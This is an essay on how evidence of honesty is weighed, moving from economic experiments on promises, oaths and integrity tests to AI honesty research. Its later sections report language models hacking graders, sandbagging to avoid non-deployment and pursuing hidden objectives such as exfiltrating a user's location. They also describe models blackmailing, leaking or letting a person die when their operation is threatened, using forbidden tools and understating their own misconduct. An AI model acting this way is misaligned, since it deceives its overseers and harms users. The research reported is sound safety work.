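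Admissions also lose their value when defectors admit their plans no more often than cooperators announce defection in error. In Charness's prisoner's dilemma, senders announced defection before 17 of their 81 defections and 2 of their 9 acts of cooperation, a ratio slightly below 1. Nine acts of cooperation are far too few to establish a ratio, but they show that a couple of slips can make an admission uninformative. In Duffy and Feltovich's prisoner's dilemma, players announced defection before 14 percent of their cooperative choices, through carelessness or a change of mind. If higher stakes had led defectors to admit their plans only 5 percent of the time, while the rate for cooperators stayed at 14 percent, "I will defect" would have been evidence of cooperation. With more money at stake, however, cooperators would probably choose their words more carefully too.

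## Asking questions that honest and dishonest agents answer differently

"Are you honest?" is a poor question because anyone can see which answer the questioner wants, and a dishonest person loses nothing by giving it. A shop owner choosing a manager can make the desired answer less obvious by asking a candidate what he thinks of other people or what he did in his last job, since a dishonest man may not see what he ought to hide. She can also have him give his word, which makes him more reluctant to lie if he dislikes breaking promises, or make it easier for him to tell the truth by assuring him that he won't suffer for admitting to something. Each method can raise the likelihood ratio of his answer above 1, though often by less than she would like.

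### Questions about other people

Surveys have long asked people whether most others can be trusted or whether you can't be too careful. Economists use the answers to compare levels of trust between countries. To find out what the answers measure, Glaeser, Laibson and colleagues gave 258 Harvard undergraduates a long anonymous questionnaire (*Measuring Trust*, 2000). Three to four weeks later, 196 of them played a version of the trust game for real money. The investor had $15 and could send any part of it to the allocator. The experimenters doubled this amount, and the allocator returned as much as he liked. Investors sent $12.41 on average, and allocators returned 45.5 percent of what they received, slightly less than the 50 percent needed to repay the investor.

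The survey question was almost useless for predicting who would trust. Investors who had said that most people can be trusted sent 22 cents more than the others, a difference well within the margin of error. Of twelve attitude measures, including two long psychological scales, only two predicted how much investors sent, and both were specifically about strangers.

The same attitudes were a better guide to who would *deserve* trust. Glaeser and colleagues combined three questions about whether other people can be trusted, try to be fair and try to be helpful. The combined score correlated at 0.34 with the share of the money that an allocator gave back. (A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no straight-line relation.) Allocators' descriptions of their own trustworthiness had a slightly negative relation to what they returned, too small to distinguish from zero.

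A correlation can be turned into a rough likelihood ratio by assuming that both scores follow a bell curve and splitting people at the midpoint of each. With a correlation of 0.34, about 61 percent of the more trustworthy half would score above the midpoint on the questionnaire, compared with 39 percent of the less trustworthy half. The ratio is 1.6, about the same as for a promise to cooperate in Duffy and Feltovich's prisoner's dilemma.

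*Understanding Trust* (Sapienza, Toldra-Simats and Zingales, 2013) offers an explanation. In the study, 502 business students in Chicago played the trust game in both roles and stated how much they expected an allocator to return for each sum an investor might send. Their answers to the survey question correlated with these expectations, at least for larger sums, and the expectations correlated with what the students themselves returned as allocators. People apparently predict how strangers will act from their own inclinations. An allocator who would keep the money expects others to keep it too, so he says that one can't be too careful, without realizing that his answer reveals something about himself. Sending money also depends on the investor's generosity and attitude to risk, which may be why her opinion of other people predicted it so poorly.

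Later studies only partly agree. In *A Nation-Wide Laboratory*, Fehr, Fischbacher and colleagues (2003) had 429 people play a similar game as part of a survey of the German population. Questions about strangers and about past acts of trust predicted how much the first player sent. None of the trust questions came close to predicting how much the second player sent back.

The two games differed in one important detail. At Harvard only the investor started with money, so she might send some merely to share it, whereas in Germany both players started with 10 euros. *Measuring trust* (Aksoy, Harwell and colleagues, 2018) reproduced the Harvard results with the Harvard rules, but when both players started with money, survey answers did predict how much people sent. This does much to settle the dispute about trusting, but not the one about trustworthiness. The Harvard correlation comes from 88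 allocators at one university. Sapienza and colleagues mention a 2003 study by Lazzarini and others that also found it, but the German sample, which represents a whole population, did not show it.

Even if the finding holds, an employer could not rely on it for long. The Harvard students answered anonymously and had nothing to gain by appearing to trust people. A job applicant who knows what the question is for will say that most people can be trusted, whether he is honest or not.

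### Questions about past acts

Lying is riskier when the question is about what someone has done. An applicant asked "Are you reliable?" can decide what counts as reliable, but "Have you ever been dismissed?" has a definite answer that a former employer also knows.

Glaeser and colleagues asked students how often they lent money to friends, lent them possessions and left their door unlocked. An index of these habits correlated at 0.22 with the amount an investor sent. Similar questions were the best predictors of trusting in the German survey. These students and survey respondents had little reason to lie, since no job depended on their answers.

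Students in the Harvard survey reported how often they lied to their parents, roommates, acquaintances and close friends. Those who reported less lying returned slightly more money, but the estimated effect was barely larger than its standard error, so it could easily be due to chance. Habitual liars may have lied in their answers, in which case only the admissions would be informative. The owner will learn more from asking a manager about his last job if he knows she intends to call his last employer.

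### Integrity tests

Employers have turned both kinds of question into standard questionnaires. In an *overt integrity test*, job applicants say how common they think employee theft is, whether a worker who takes something small should be fired, whether they have ever been tempted to steal, and how much they have taken from earlier employers. These tests spread in the United States after a 1988 law stopped most private employers from using lie detectors on applicants.

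In principle these tests avoid the circularity of relying on a claim of honesty, because the employer does not have to believe the answers. She only needs to know whether applicants who gave certain answers later stole more than those who answered differently. The tests' usefulness therefore depends on how well researchers measured what applicants did afterwards.

*Comprehensive Meta-Analysis of Integrity Test Validities* (Ones, Viswesvaran and Schmidt, 1993) pooled 665 correlations between test scores and later outcomes, and estimated a correlation of 0.41 with supervisors' ratings of job performance. *The Criterion-Related Validity of Integrity Tests* (Van Iddekinge and colleagues, 2012) included only studies that met professional standards for validating a test, and estimated a correlation of 0.15 from 104 of them. The table gives the main figures from both papers, corrected for the unreliability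 of the outcome measures, with the same rough conversion to likelihood ratios as before.

| Outcome | Evidence | Correlation | Approximate likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job performance | Ones and colleagues | 0.41 | 1.7 |
| Job performance | Van Iddekinge and colleagues, all studies | 0.15 | 1.2 |
| Job performance | Their studies by test publishers | 0.27 | 1.4 |
| Job performance | Their studies by other researchers | 0.12 | 1.2 |
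| Theft and other misconduct | Employees' own reports | 0.42 | 1.8 |
| Theft and other misconduct | Employers' records | 0.15 | 1.2 |
| Theft and other misconduct | Other people's reports | 0.11 | 1.2 |

Part of the gap between 0.41 and 0.15 comes from a statistical correction in the 1993 estimate. Employers mostly hire high scorers, which narrows the range of scores among the people whose later work anyone can observe and so weakens the correlation. When Van Iddekinge and colleagues tried correcting for this, their figure rose only to 0.18.

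The choice of studies matters more. Much of the evidence comes from companies that sell the tests, often in unpublished reports that outsiders can't examine. The companies' studies found a correlation more than twice as large as other researchers did. That may be because the companies tend not to release disappointing results, but they may also know better how to run their own tests. Ones and her colleagues objected that the 2012 analysis had left out a great deal of relevant evidence, and the two teams did not reach agreement.

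The figures for misconduct have a second problem. The test looks most accurate when it is checked against employees' own reports of how much they have stolen. But someone who admits to theft on the test will presumably also admit to it on a later questionnaire, and someone who hides it once will hide it again. The two answers would agree even if neither reflected how much the person had stolen.

Employers' records do not depend on the employee's word, but they miss every theft that nobody noticed, so the true correlation is probably higher than 0.15, though still below 0.42. Either way, a good score should change the owner's opinion only a little, and she should still count the till.

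### Promises

A promise can make people less willing to lie even when nobody will enforce it, because some people dislike breaking their word. This may depend on how the listener obtains the promise. In the Harvard experiment, half the allocators could tick a box promising to return at least as much as the investor sent, and 46 of these 47 ticked it. On average, allocators offered the box returned the same share as those who weren't. The promise did make their behaviour more uniform. 68 percent returned exactly what the investor had sent, compared with 48 percent of the others, and both very selfish and very generous returns became rarer. But an investor learned practically nothing about her partner from a ticked box, because almost everyone ticked it.

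In *Promises and Partnership* (2006), Gary Charness and Martin Dufwenberg let players write their own messages. The first player could stay out, which gave each player $5, or trust the second. A trusted second player could take $14 and leave the first with nothing, or take $10 and roll a die that gave the first player $12 five times in six. An unlucky roll also left the first player with nothing, so she could not tell bad luck from betrayal. When the second player could write to the first beforehand, the share of second players who chose to roll rose from 44 to 67 percent, and the share of first players who trusted rose from 56 to 74 percent. Many of the messages contained promises.

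Charness and Dufwenberg explain promise-keeping by guilt. A promise leads the other player to expect fair treatment, and people feel bad about disappointing an expectation they know of. Christoph Vanberg tested that explanation in *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?* (2008) by switching some players' partners after they had exchanged messages. Players did not feel bound by a promise that somebody else had made to their new partner, even though they knew the new partner expected as much as the old one had. It seems to matter to people that they made the promise themselves.

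Kirchsteiger, Legros and Aghadadashli (2021) measured this reluctance in *Cheap Talk Is Not Cheap*. Each round, a computer assigned every player a cooperative or defecting type with equal probability, and told only that player their type. A cooperative type earned 50 points if both players chose the high action and 20 if both chose the low one. A defecting type always earned more from the low action. Before choosing, each player could send the message "I will play H" (the high action) or send nothing. In some sessions sending the message was free, and in others the sender lost 3 points.

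Only 43 percent of defecting types promised, compared with 82 percent of cooperative types, even though a defecting type gains from a free promise if his partner believes it and plays high.

Kirchsteiger and colleagues account for this by supposing that half of all people are promise-keepers, who keep any promise they make. A promise-keeper who is a defecting type stays silent, because a promise would oblige him to choose an action that loses him money. Everyone else promises. More generally, if a share π of people are promise-keepers, all the cooperative types promise but only 1 − π of the defecting types do, so a promise has a likelihood ratio of 1/(1 − π). When π is one half, the ratio is 2, close to the 1.9 in the experiment. For the ratio to reach 10, nine in ten people would have to be promise-keepers.

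| Cost of promising | Cooperative types who promised | Defecting types who promised | Ratio for a promise (favours cooperative) | Ratio for silence (favours defecting) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 82% | 43% | 1.9 | 3.2 |
| 3 points | 49% | 4% | 12 | 1.9 |

The promise was far more convincing when players had to pay to make it. A cooperative player could gain up to 30 points if the promise persuaded the partner, but a defector could gain only 4, and few players would pay 3 points for a chance at 4. A charge separates honest people from dishonest ones when the honest have more to gain from being believed.

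Yet cooperative types earned more when promises were free, averaging 30.8 points a round, compared with 26.8 when promises carried a charge and 21.7 when nobody could send messages. Half of the cooperative types had been unwilling to pay the charge, so players could no longer infer much from a partner's silence. When two cooperative types met, both chose the high action 63 percent of the time, compared with 81 percent when promises were free. An owner who demands an expensive guarantee from every applicant may likewise lose honest applicants who can't afford it or don't want to pay.

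The defecting types who did promise usually broke their word. Even when both players had promised, these types chose the high action only a third of the time. Those who stayed silent gave up only 4 points, worth 16 cents. The experiment shows that about half of people will forgo that much to avoid a broken promise, but this is little evidence of what a manager would do alone with a full till.

### Oaths

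A person who takes an oath commits to honesty in general, before knowing what he will have to be honest about. In *Coordination with Communication under Oath*, Jacquemet, Luchini and colleagues (2015) invited people in Paris, one at a time, to sign a form headed "solemn oath" before an experiment, swearing on their honour to tell the truth throughout. They were free to refuse, and 54 of 60 signed. Because nearly everyone signed, a signature was poor evidence of whether a person was honest, and any benefit of the oath had to come from its effect on what people said and did later.

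In the game that followed, a receiver could take a safe 9.75 euros or rely on a sender. Relying on the sender paid 10 euros if she acted reliably and 3 if she didn't, so it made sense only if the chance of being let down was below 3.6 percent. The sender got 5 euros for acting reliably and 4.75 for letting the receiver down. She therefore had no reason to be unreliable, but without the oath, senders chose the unreliable action a fifth of the time. Before either player chose, the sender could announce what she would do.

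| | No oath | Oath |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds in which the sender truthfully announced her choice | 75.7% | 93.7% |
| Receivers who relied on the sender | 59.3% | 77.3% |
| Both players reached the best outcome | 52.7% | 75.0% |

The same counts show that, without the oath, senders let down about 11 percent of the receivers who relied on them. As a group, those receivers would have earned more by playing safe. With the oath, the figure was about 3 percent, just low enough to make relying on the sender worthwhile.

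Jacquemet and colleagues also ran the game without messages. There, the best outcome was slightly less common with the oath (35.7 percent) than without it (41.3 percent). The oath evidently worked through what people said, rather than by making them more cooperative in general. But these senders lost money by being unreliable, so the experiment didn't test whether an oath restrains people who have a reason to cheat. The owner can fairly expect an oath to make a well-disposed manager more careful about what he tells her, but she has much less reason to think it would restrain one who wants the money.

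### Rewarding an AI system for admitting misconduct

People usually hide misconduct because they would lose something by admitting it. An employer can offer to overlook what an employee admits, but the employee may not believe the offer. An AI developer has a more direct method, because the developer decides what the model gains by telling the truth. Developers train language models partly by *reinforcement learning*, in which a grader scores the model's outputs and training makes high-scoring kinds of output more likely. If a model can get a high score by fooling the grader, training may teach it to do so, and to hide this when a user asks.

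Manas Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI published a method based on this idea in *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (December 2025). After a version of GPT-5 Thinking answers a request, it receives a second instruction to write a confession, a report listing what the answer was supposed to achieve, whether it did so, and any doubts. A separate grader scores the confession only for honesty, and this score doesn't change the one for the original answer. A model that cheated on the task therefore keeps its reward for cheating and can earn a second one by admitting it. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares this to a tip line where the model can turn itself in.

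The second grader can make mistakes too, so a model might learn to fool both. Barak and colleagues argue that reporting honestly is usually easier. Suppose an honest attempt at a hard programming task has a 10 percent chance of passing the tests, while a trick has a 50 percent chance. Training will then favour the trick. When the model reports on what it did, a false report might also have a 50 percent chance of convincing the second grader. But the model can instead point to the line of code that contains the trick, which the grader can easily check. If that succeeds more than half the time, training will favour the honest report.

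They tested this with a grader that was bad at counting. The task was to write sentences of fixed lengths, and the model learned to put "(12)" after a sentence that did not have twelve words. As training went on, the grader caught fewer of these failures in the answers. The same grader scored the confessions, yet they became more accurate, eventually approaching 100 percent.

The training also had some effect in situations it had not covered. According to *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth*, an outside account of the original experiments, in 11 of 12 evaluations the model confessed at least half the time when it misbehaved. In later tests, Barak and colleagues found that training made the model more likely to call its misconduct a failure instead of saying it was unsure. The model did worse in a test of *sandbagging*, or deliberately performing badly, in which it read that the developers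 would not deploy it if it scored above 50 percent. It often admitted giving wrong answers but left out that it did so to stay below the threshold. Barak and colleagues consider most of these cases borderline, but the reason for the wrong answers matters more than the answers themselves to someone deciding whether to trust the model.

These results don't clearly show that the model became more honest. It already confessed fairly often before the training, and the evaluations gave it an incentive to misbehave but no particular reason to hide it afterwards. Barak and colleagues report that failures to confess came more often from confusion than from intentional misconduct, so the training may have mainly taught the model to check its work more thoroughly.

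Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, tested OpenAI's GPT-4.1 under pressure to lie. They first trained it on 770 short exchanges about school-level facts. In half of them the model gave a false answer, and in all of them it then said correctly whether its answer had been true. Nothing in the training concerned secrets or hidden aims. They then gave the model long tasks with an objective it was told to keep secret. In one, it had to book a group's flights only with American Airlines, though other airlines were much cheaper. In another, it had to send a user's location to an outside email address. They questioned the model afterwards.

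Before the training, GPT-4.1 always denied having a hidden objective, whether it had one or not. Its denial therefore had a likelihood ratio of 1, like the claim to be a knight, which knights and knaves both make. After the training, it admitted to nearly all the hidden objectives and made false admissions at most 1 percent of the time. Those rates give an admission a likelihood ratio of roughly 100 or more, and a denial a ratio of at least 25 in favour of there being no hidden objective. Follow-up questions drew out between 28 and 100 percent of the details of the objective, depending on the task, compared with none before the training. In three of the four tasks, this held even when the researchers supplied an innocent cover story. The training did not stop the model from carrying out its hidden objective.

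Two variations help explain why such simple lessons carried over. In one, the researchers wrote false answers for the model and trained it only to admit that they were false, not to produce them. The model then revealed no details of its hidden objectives, so it had to practise admitting its own errors. In the other, they used hard questions on which the model was confidently wrong. Training it to give the factually correct verdict on its answers had little effect on its later honesty, but training it to say what it *believed* about them had a large effect. The useful lesson was apparently to report its own view, whether or not that view was correct.

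The trained model may have confessed partly because it had become less obedient. It followed its developer's instructions over a user's conflicting ones 61 percent of the time, down from 72 percent, and the order to keep the objective secret was itself a developer instruction. Li and colleagues acknowledge this but doubt that it is the main cause. They also point out that they put the objectives into the model's instructions, where it could read them. An objective that a model picks up during training might be harder to draw out.

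Two papers from 2026 take the idea further. In *Training agents to self-report misbehavior*, Lee, Chen and Korbak trained AI agents to call a reporting tool whenever they covertly misbehaved. The training used misconduct the researchers had ordered, but the agents also reported misconduct that no one had ordered. *Split Personality Training* puts the honest reporter in a removable set of extra weights (weights are the numbers a model learns in training). The developer switches these off while the model does its ordinary work, so training the reporter can't change how the model behaves.

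Honesty does not always spread so readily from one task to another. *Models don't seem to be dishonest in the way humans are* describes models trained to give either true or false answers on one task and then tested on unrelated ones, including questions on subjects that the Chinese state censors. The training changed their answers on these tests by the same amount whether they had learned to give true answers or false ones. A developer therefore can't assume that a model trained to tell the truth about one thing will do so about another, and has to test it where it would otherwise have lied. Even an honest model can report only what it can put into words, and training on examples of behaviour may give it an objective that it cannot describe.

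## Testing whether a language model's self-description is about that model

People can't always say what influences them, and they often don't notice this because an explanation usually comes to mind anyway. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson made the classic case for this in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one experiment, shoppers examined four pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row and said which was best. The pairs were identical, yet shoppers chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. None of them gave position as a reason, and when the experimenters suggested it, nearly all denied that it had mattered. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people in this situation rely on a common theory of why anyone would make such a choice, rather than observing their own minds. Their explanation is therefore right only when the theory happens to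 fit, and a stranger who heard the situation described would give much the same one.

A manager who sincerely says he would never take money may likewise be describing what he believes about decent managers. The owner could hardly find out, since she can't put him in front of the same till several hundred times with no memory of the earlier evenings. Researchers can start a language model in the same situation hundreds of times, count how often it misbehaves, and ask a fresh copy how often it would misbehave.

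### Predicted and measured rates

In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) did this for nine kinds of behaviour and twelve model entries. Six entries were small or medium-sized models. The other six were three larger models (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro), each tested with and without *reasoning*, a setting in which the model writes out its working before it answers.

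For example, Blandfort and Pawar tested *sycophancy*, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. After the model answered a multiple-choice question correctly, the user insisted that a different option was right. They counted how often the model gave up its correct answer in each of 23 academic subjects. Then they described the situation to the model and asked in how many cases out of 100 it would give way. The score was the correlation, across subjects, between the predicted and measured rates. A model's predictions could be too high or too low overall and still score well if they were higher for the subjects in which it gave way more often. Llama 3.3, one of the smaller models, scored zero because it predicted the same rate, 0 percent, for every subject.

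Blandfort and Pawar chose the wording of their questions using one set of situations and scored it once on another, so that no method would look better than it was by chance. They also dropped cases in which the measured rates were too noisy or too uniform to predict.

### Why a correlation alone does not show self-knowledge

Suppose the manager says he would be more tempted by a full till than by a nearly empty one. That is probably true of him, but it is probably true of managers in general. So if his predictions about himself matched his conduct, the owner could not tell whether he knew himself or just knew what people are like. The difference matters because she can learn what managers are generally like without asking him, and because that general knowledge will be wrong wherever he differs from other managers.

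Blandfort and Pawar therefore repeated each question, this time asking the model what "capable AI agents in general" would do in the same situation. They also checked how well other models' answers about themselves, and those models' measured behaviour, predicted what the original model did. If a model's answers about itself contain information specific to that model, they should predict its behaviour better than other models' answers do.

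These comparisons mean little where all models behave alike, so Blandfort and Pawar estimated how much of the measurable variation in each test was specific to the individual model. It was about 4 percent for factual knowledge, since nearly all models do worse on the same subjects. It was about 97 percent for a test in which the model plays an airline's customer service agent and a customer keeps demanding something that company policy forbids. There was much for a model to know about itself in that test, even if some of it was impossible for any model to report.

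### What the comparisons found

The table gives each method's correlation with the model's measured behaviour, averaged over models and tests. The last column converts this correlation into a likelihood ratio in the same rough way as for the Harvard questionnaire. Here the ratio is for whether a given situation is among the half in which the model shows the behaviour most often, which is a narrower question than honesty.

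| Basis of the prediction | Average correlation | Approximate likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Model asked about itself, from a description | 0.04 | 1.05 |
| Model asked about AI agents in general, from a description | 0.16 | 1.2 |
| Model shown its own measured rates in other situations | 0.19 | 1.3 |
| A different model shown the same record | 0.28 | 1.4 |
| Model asked about itself and shown the exact test items | 0.24 | 1.4 |
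| Model asked about AI agents in general and shown the items | 0.28 | 1.4 |
| Other models' answers about themselves, with the items | 0.35 | 1.6 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 | 2.1 |

When a model had only a description to go on, its statement about itself barely predicted its behaviour. Showing it the exact questions it would face raised the correlation to 0.24. That need not reflect self-knowledge, because its answers to the same question about AI agents in general predicted its behaviour about as well (0.28, a difference within the margin of error), and other models' answers about themselves predicted it better. Part of that last advantage may come from averaging, because the mean of several answers is steadier than a single one. Matching each model's answers with the behaviour of one model at a time avoids this problem. Those answers correlated at 0.27 with the behaviour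 of the model that gave them and at 0.25 with that of other models.

The comparison behind the 0.53 figure is uneven, because that figure is based on real measurements and the other methods use only answers. In practice, someone who wants to know where a model will misbehave learns more from the records of similar models than from the model's account of itself, except for behaviour in which models differ. The next table gives the results for each test.

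| Behaviour measured | Asked about itself | Asked about itself, shown items | Other models' behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treating people differently by age, sex or race | −0.11 | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| Using a forbidden tool under pressure | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.46 |
| Answering factual questions correctly | 0.06 | 0.43 | 0.83 |
| Abandoning a correct answer when the user objects | 0.03 | 0.37 | 0.67 |
| Choosing a wrong answer that earns more points | 0.02 | 0.29 | 0.89 |
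| Breaking airline policy for a customer | 0.01 | 0.11 | −0.09 |
| Passing the airline customer to a human | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.38 |
| Lying under pressure | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.73 |
| Blackmail, leaking or letting someone die | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.30 |

Self-knowledge would have been most useful in the airline policy test, because the records of other models did not help predict what a model would do. But the models' own predictions were hardly better. This is limited evidence, because each model was tested on only seven situations and saw only the opening of a long conversation before predicting how it would end.

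Blandfort and Pawar asked six models, including Llama 3.3, how well Llama 3.3 would do in each academic subject, referring to it by name. The other five models all predicted Llama's results better (correlations of 0.29 to 0.50) than Llama did (0.07).

After allowing for everything that other models' behaviour could predict, a model's answers about the exact items still correlated weakly with its conduct (0.12). Blandfort and Pawar warn that this may only reflect careful reading of the items, which any capable reader could do. The study found no clear evidence that larger models described themselves more accurately than smaller ones, though it could not rule out a small improvement.

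Blandfort and Pawar suggest that the models have learned a general picture of AI assistants from the many texts about them, and that ordinary training never rewards a model for tracking its own tendencies. Nisbett and Wilson similarly thought that shoppers explained their choices using general beliefs about why people choose things.

### Ignorance or denial

A model may also fail to report behaviour it could describe accurately. Blandfort and Pawar tried a technique that survey researchers use for embarrassing questions. The respondent sees a list of behaviours and says only how many apply. Comparing answers to lists with and without the embarrassing behaviour gives an estimate of how common it is. The technique revealed nothing in the four tests where they tried it, with a correlation of 0.00.

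Other evidence points to some denial. Models did better (0.22) when they only had to say which of two situations was more likely to lead them astray, which didn't require them to admit to a rate. In the test of forbidden tools, every model denied that it would ever use one, and said the same about any other model it was asked about by name. Their answers varied with the situation only when the question was about AI agents in general. So some models evidently hold back part of what they could say, but that part seems to be knowledge about AI systems in general. Blandfort and Pawar concede that their experiments can't fully separate ignorance from deliberate misreporting.

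### The bias in a model's favour

Models consistently rated themselves more favourably than AI agents in general. On the six tests where a high rate means harmful behaviour, models given only a description of the test estimated their own rate as 15 percentage points lower than the rate for AI agents in general. The gap was 9 points when they could see the test items. On factual questions, where a high rate is good, they estimated their own rate as slightly higher than that of AI agents in general. They understated their actual use of forbidden tools by 42 points.

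Plainer wording could make the denial worse. The average rate that Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite predicted for itself fell from 75 percent to zero when Blandfort and Pawar added an explanation of how they would measure the behaviour, which included choosing the wrong answer for points.

Blandfort and Pawar recommend asking about AI agents in general, since that removes most of the understatement. Their figures suggest that an evaluator who does this will be misled in the model's favour less often, but that the answers will be about as inaccurate overall. The typical error was no smaller for the general question (27 points, against 25 for the question about the model itself), because those answers erred in both directions. On choosing wrong answers for points, for example, they overstated the true rate by 31 points.

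### Watching a model in newly written scenarios

Blandfort and Pawar also tried to predict a model's behaviour by observing it in new scenarios. A separate model read the description of each situation and wrote 25 scenarios to match it. The model under test went through each scenario twice, and a third model judged whether it had misbehaved. This was the most resource-intensive of their methods, but its average correlation with behaviour on the original test was only 0.14. That was better than asking the model about itself with only a description of the situation, but not better than asking it while showing it the test items. Giving the scenario writer ten of the real test items to imitate did not help (0.11).

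The exception was the test in which a model carrying out tasks inside a company learns of a threat to its goals or its continued operation, and can respond by blackmailing someone, leaking documents or letting a person die. On this test, results on the new scenarios correlated at 0.56 with the original results, better than any other method, when the scenario writer worked only from a summary. Those scenarios went straight to the decision. The correlation fell to 0.27 when the writer had seen the real items. Blandfort and Pawar found that it then copied their outward form, an inbox full of emails, but rarely recreated the pressure that had led models to act badly. Models behaved well in nearly all the imitations of the lethal scenario, although some had let the person die in up to 85 percent of the original runs.

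Watching an agent in a staged situation is informative only if the situation contains whatever triggers the conduct being tested. A shop owner who leaves a banknote on the floor to see whether the manager hands it in may learn little about whether he steals from the till.

### Models that describe a change in themselves

Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) reported more hopeful results in an earlier study, *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*. They *fine-tuned* three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, meaning that they trained the finished models further on a small set of examples. Some models learned from 800 trivia questions with wrong answers, and others from 6,000 programming tasks with insecure code. Such training can make a model behave badly in general, for example by giving dangerous advice or insulting people,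 even though nothing in the examples asks for it. Researchers call this effect *emergent misalignment*. Vaugrante and her colleagues then reversed the training with correct answers or secure code.

At each stage they measured how harmful the models' replies were to 320 provocative prompts, and asked the models to rate themselves, for instance as harmless or harmful. No examples of their behaviour were in view. Both measures run from 0 to 1:

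| Training | Stage | Measured harmfulness | Self-rated harmfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | After wrong answers | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Trivia | After correct answers | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| Code | After insecure code | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| Code | After secure code | 0.24 | 0.23 |

The original models had scored close to zero. Across all fifteen versions, self-ratings and measured harmfulness had a rank correlation of 0.79, compared with 0.24 for the best average Blandfort and Pawar got by asking models about themselves.

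Much of the contrast between the two studies comes from what the models were asked. Blandfort and Pawar asked each model in which situations it would misbehave most, while Vaugrante and her colleagues asked for one overall verdict and compared it between versions that differed enormously. A man may know that he has become bad-tempered since he stopped sleeping without being able to say which of his colleagues he will snap at. The verdicts also pass a version of the control that most of Blandfort and Pawar's correlations failed. If a model were answering from a general theory of AI assistants, its answer would be the same before and after training, but these answers changed when the model did.

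It is less clear that the self-ratings changed because the model had any view of its own behaviour. Vaugrante and colleagues acknowledge that a model trained on bad examples may pick up a bad self-description along with the bad conduct. Training would then have produced its claim to be harmful in the same way as it produced the insults. There is a further doubt about the trivia models, which were trained to answer questions wrongly. A model that "believed" itself harmless and had learned to give false answers would also say that it was harmful, and would be right by accident. That explanation fits the insecure-code models less well, and their self-ratings did rise less.

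The reversal offers some evidence that a model's self-description can differ from its behaviour. In the largest trivia model, harmfulness fell from 0.80 to 0.18. The two smaller ones rated themselves much better after the corrective training, but their behaviour improved far less (the averages imply that they still scored about 0.55). The two scales are not strictly comparable, because the measure of harm took the worst of ten replies to each prompt. Still, self-ratings were much less reliable for detecting the end of a large change than its start. A developer who relied on them would have concluded that the smaller models were almost fully corrected.

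Blandfort and Pawar found a related problem when they fine-tuned four models, each on records of its own behaviour. The models learned to predict the behaviour they had trained on, but the training also changed that behaviour, so each model was partly describing how it had behaved before. The models did not get better at predicting other kinds of behaviour.

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose scoring a model directly on whether its descriptions match its conduct. They note that a developer can close any gap between the two by training the description to fit the conduct or the conduct to fit the description. The second route resembles a self-committing message, because the statement becomes true through what it leads the speaker to do. It may be the better route for someone who wants a well-behaved model, but it helps someone find out what a model is like only if the new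 conduct extends to situations that the training did not check.

### Faithful and grounded reports

Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, distinguish two requirements for a good self-report. A *faithful report* matches the agent's measured behaviour. A *grounded report* comes from the same internal cause as the behaviour it describes. For example, a manager might say he never leaves before eight because the staff handbook forbids it. His report is faithful if he never does. But if he really stays because his bus leaves at ten past, the report isn't grounded, and he will still give it after a new timetable changes when he leaves. Grounding matters most in situations that nobody has observed yet, where an evaluator would most like to be able to ask the agent what it would do.

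To study this, Atkinson and his colleagues needed behaviour that no general theory could predict. They invented 100 characters with random tastes. One was Gregor Samsa, choosing between washing machines that differed in five respects, such as noise and price. For each respect *i*, the character had a hidden weight *p<sub>i</sub>* between −100 and 100, and preferred the machine with the higher total

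*U* = *p*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>1</sub> + *p*<sub>2</sub>*x*<sub>2</sub> + … + *p*<sub>5</sub>*x*<sub>5</sub>,

where each *x<sub>i</sub>* is the machine's score in that respect, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A language model practised choosing on each character's behalf. It never saw the weights, and because they were random, common sense about washing machines could not supply them.

Atkinson and his colleagues then compared three sets of weights: the true weights, the weights implied by the model's choices, and the weights the model stated when they asked it in a separate conversation how heavily it weighed each factor. The correlation between the implied and stated weights measures faithfulness.

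After 1,000 steps of training, Qwen3-32B (an openly available model) already chose well, with the weights implied by its choices correlating at 0.82 with the true ones. But the weights it stated correlated at only 0.25 with those implied by its choices. By step 3,000, its choices had improved to 0.92 and the match between its stated and implied weights had risen to 0.83, though no one had trained it to describe itself. Smaller models in the same family learned to choose about as well, but their stated weights never came to match their choices in this way. In two of them, the stated weights tended to correlate negatively with the weights they actually used.

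This is the section's best evidence that a language model can report something about itself that it could not have got from general knowledge. It also shows that good performance implies little about self-knowledge, since at step 1,000 the model was skilled but largely unable to report what it was doing.

The explanation probably lies in where the model stores what it learns. A language model processes text through a series of layers, each working on the output of the one before. Atkinson and his colleagues switched off parts of the training layer by layer and found that the later, faithful version relied on layers five or six places earlier than the unfaithful version did. They suggest that information has to appear early enough for the parts of the model that put things into words to use it. To test this, they took a 40-layer model that had failed to become faithful and trained only its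 first 10, 15 or 20 layers. This forced the model to store the preferences early, and it became markedly more faithful.

### Whether looking inside escapes the circle

If a model uses the same stored information to choose and to report, an observer might be able to detect this without reading the report. Atkinson and his colleagues built 32 pairs of models. Both models in a pair learned the tastes of one new character from the same data, but one started from the unfaithful version of Qwen and the other from the faithful version. All 64 models chose well. For each model, the researchers estimated how much every component contributed to the model's choices and, separately, to its reports, then calculated how similar the two patterns were. On a scale where 1 means identical patterns, similarity averaged 0.34 for the faithful models and 0.08 for the unfaithful ones.

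They also tested the link by switching on only the components that mattered most for one task and measuring how well the model did the other. Faithful models needed 8 to 12 times fewer components to recover the same share of their performance, so the overlap contributed to how well they did the tasks.

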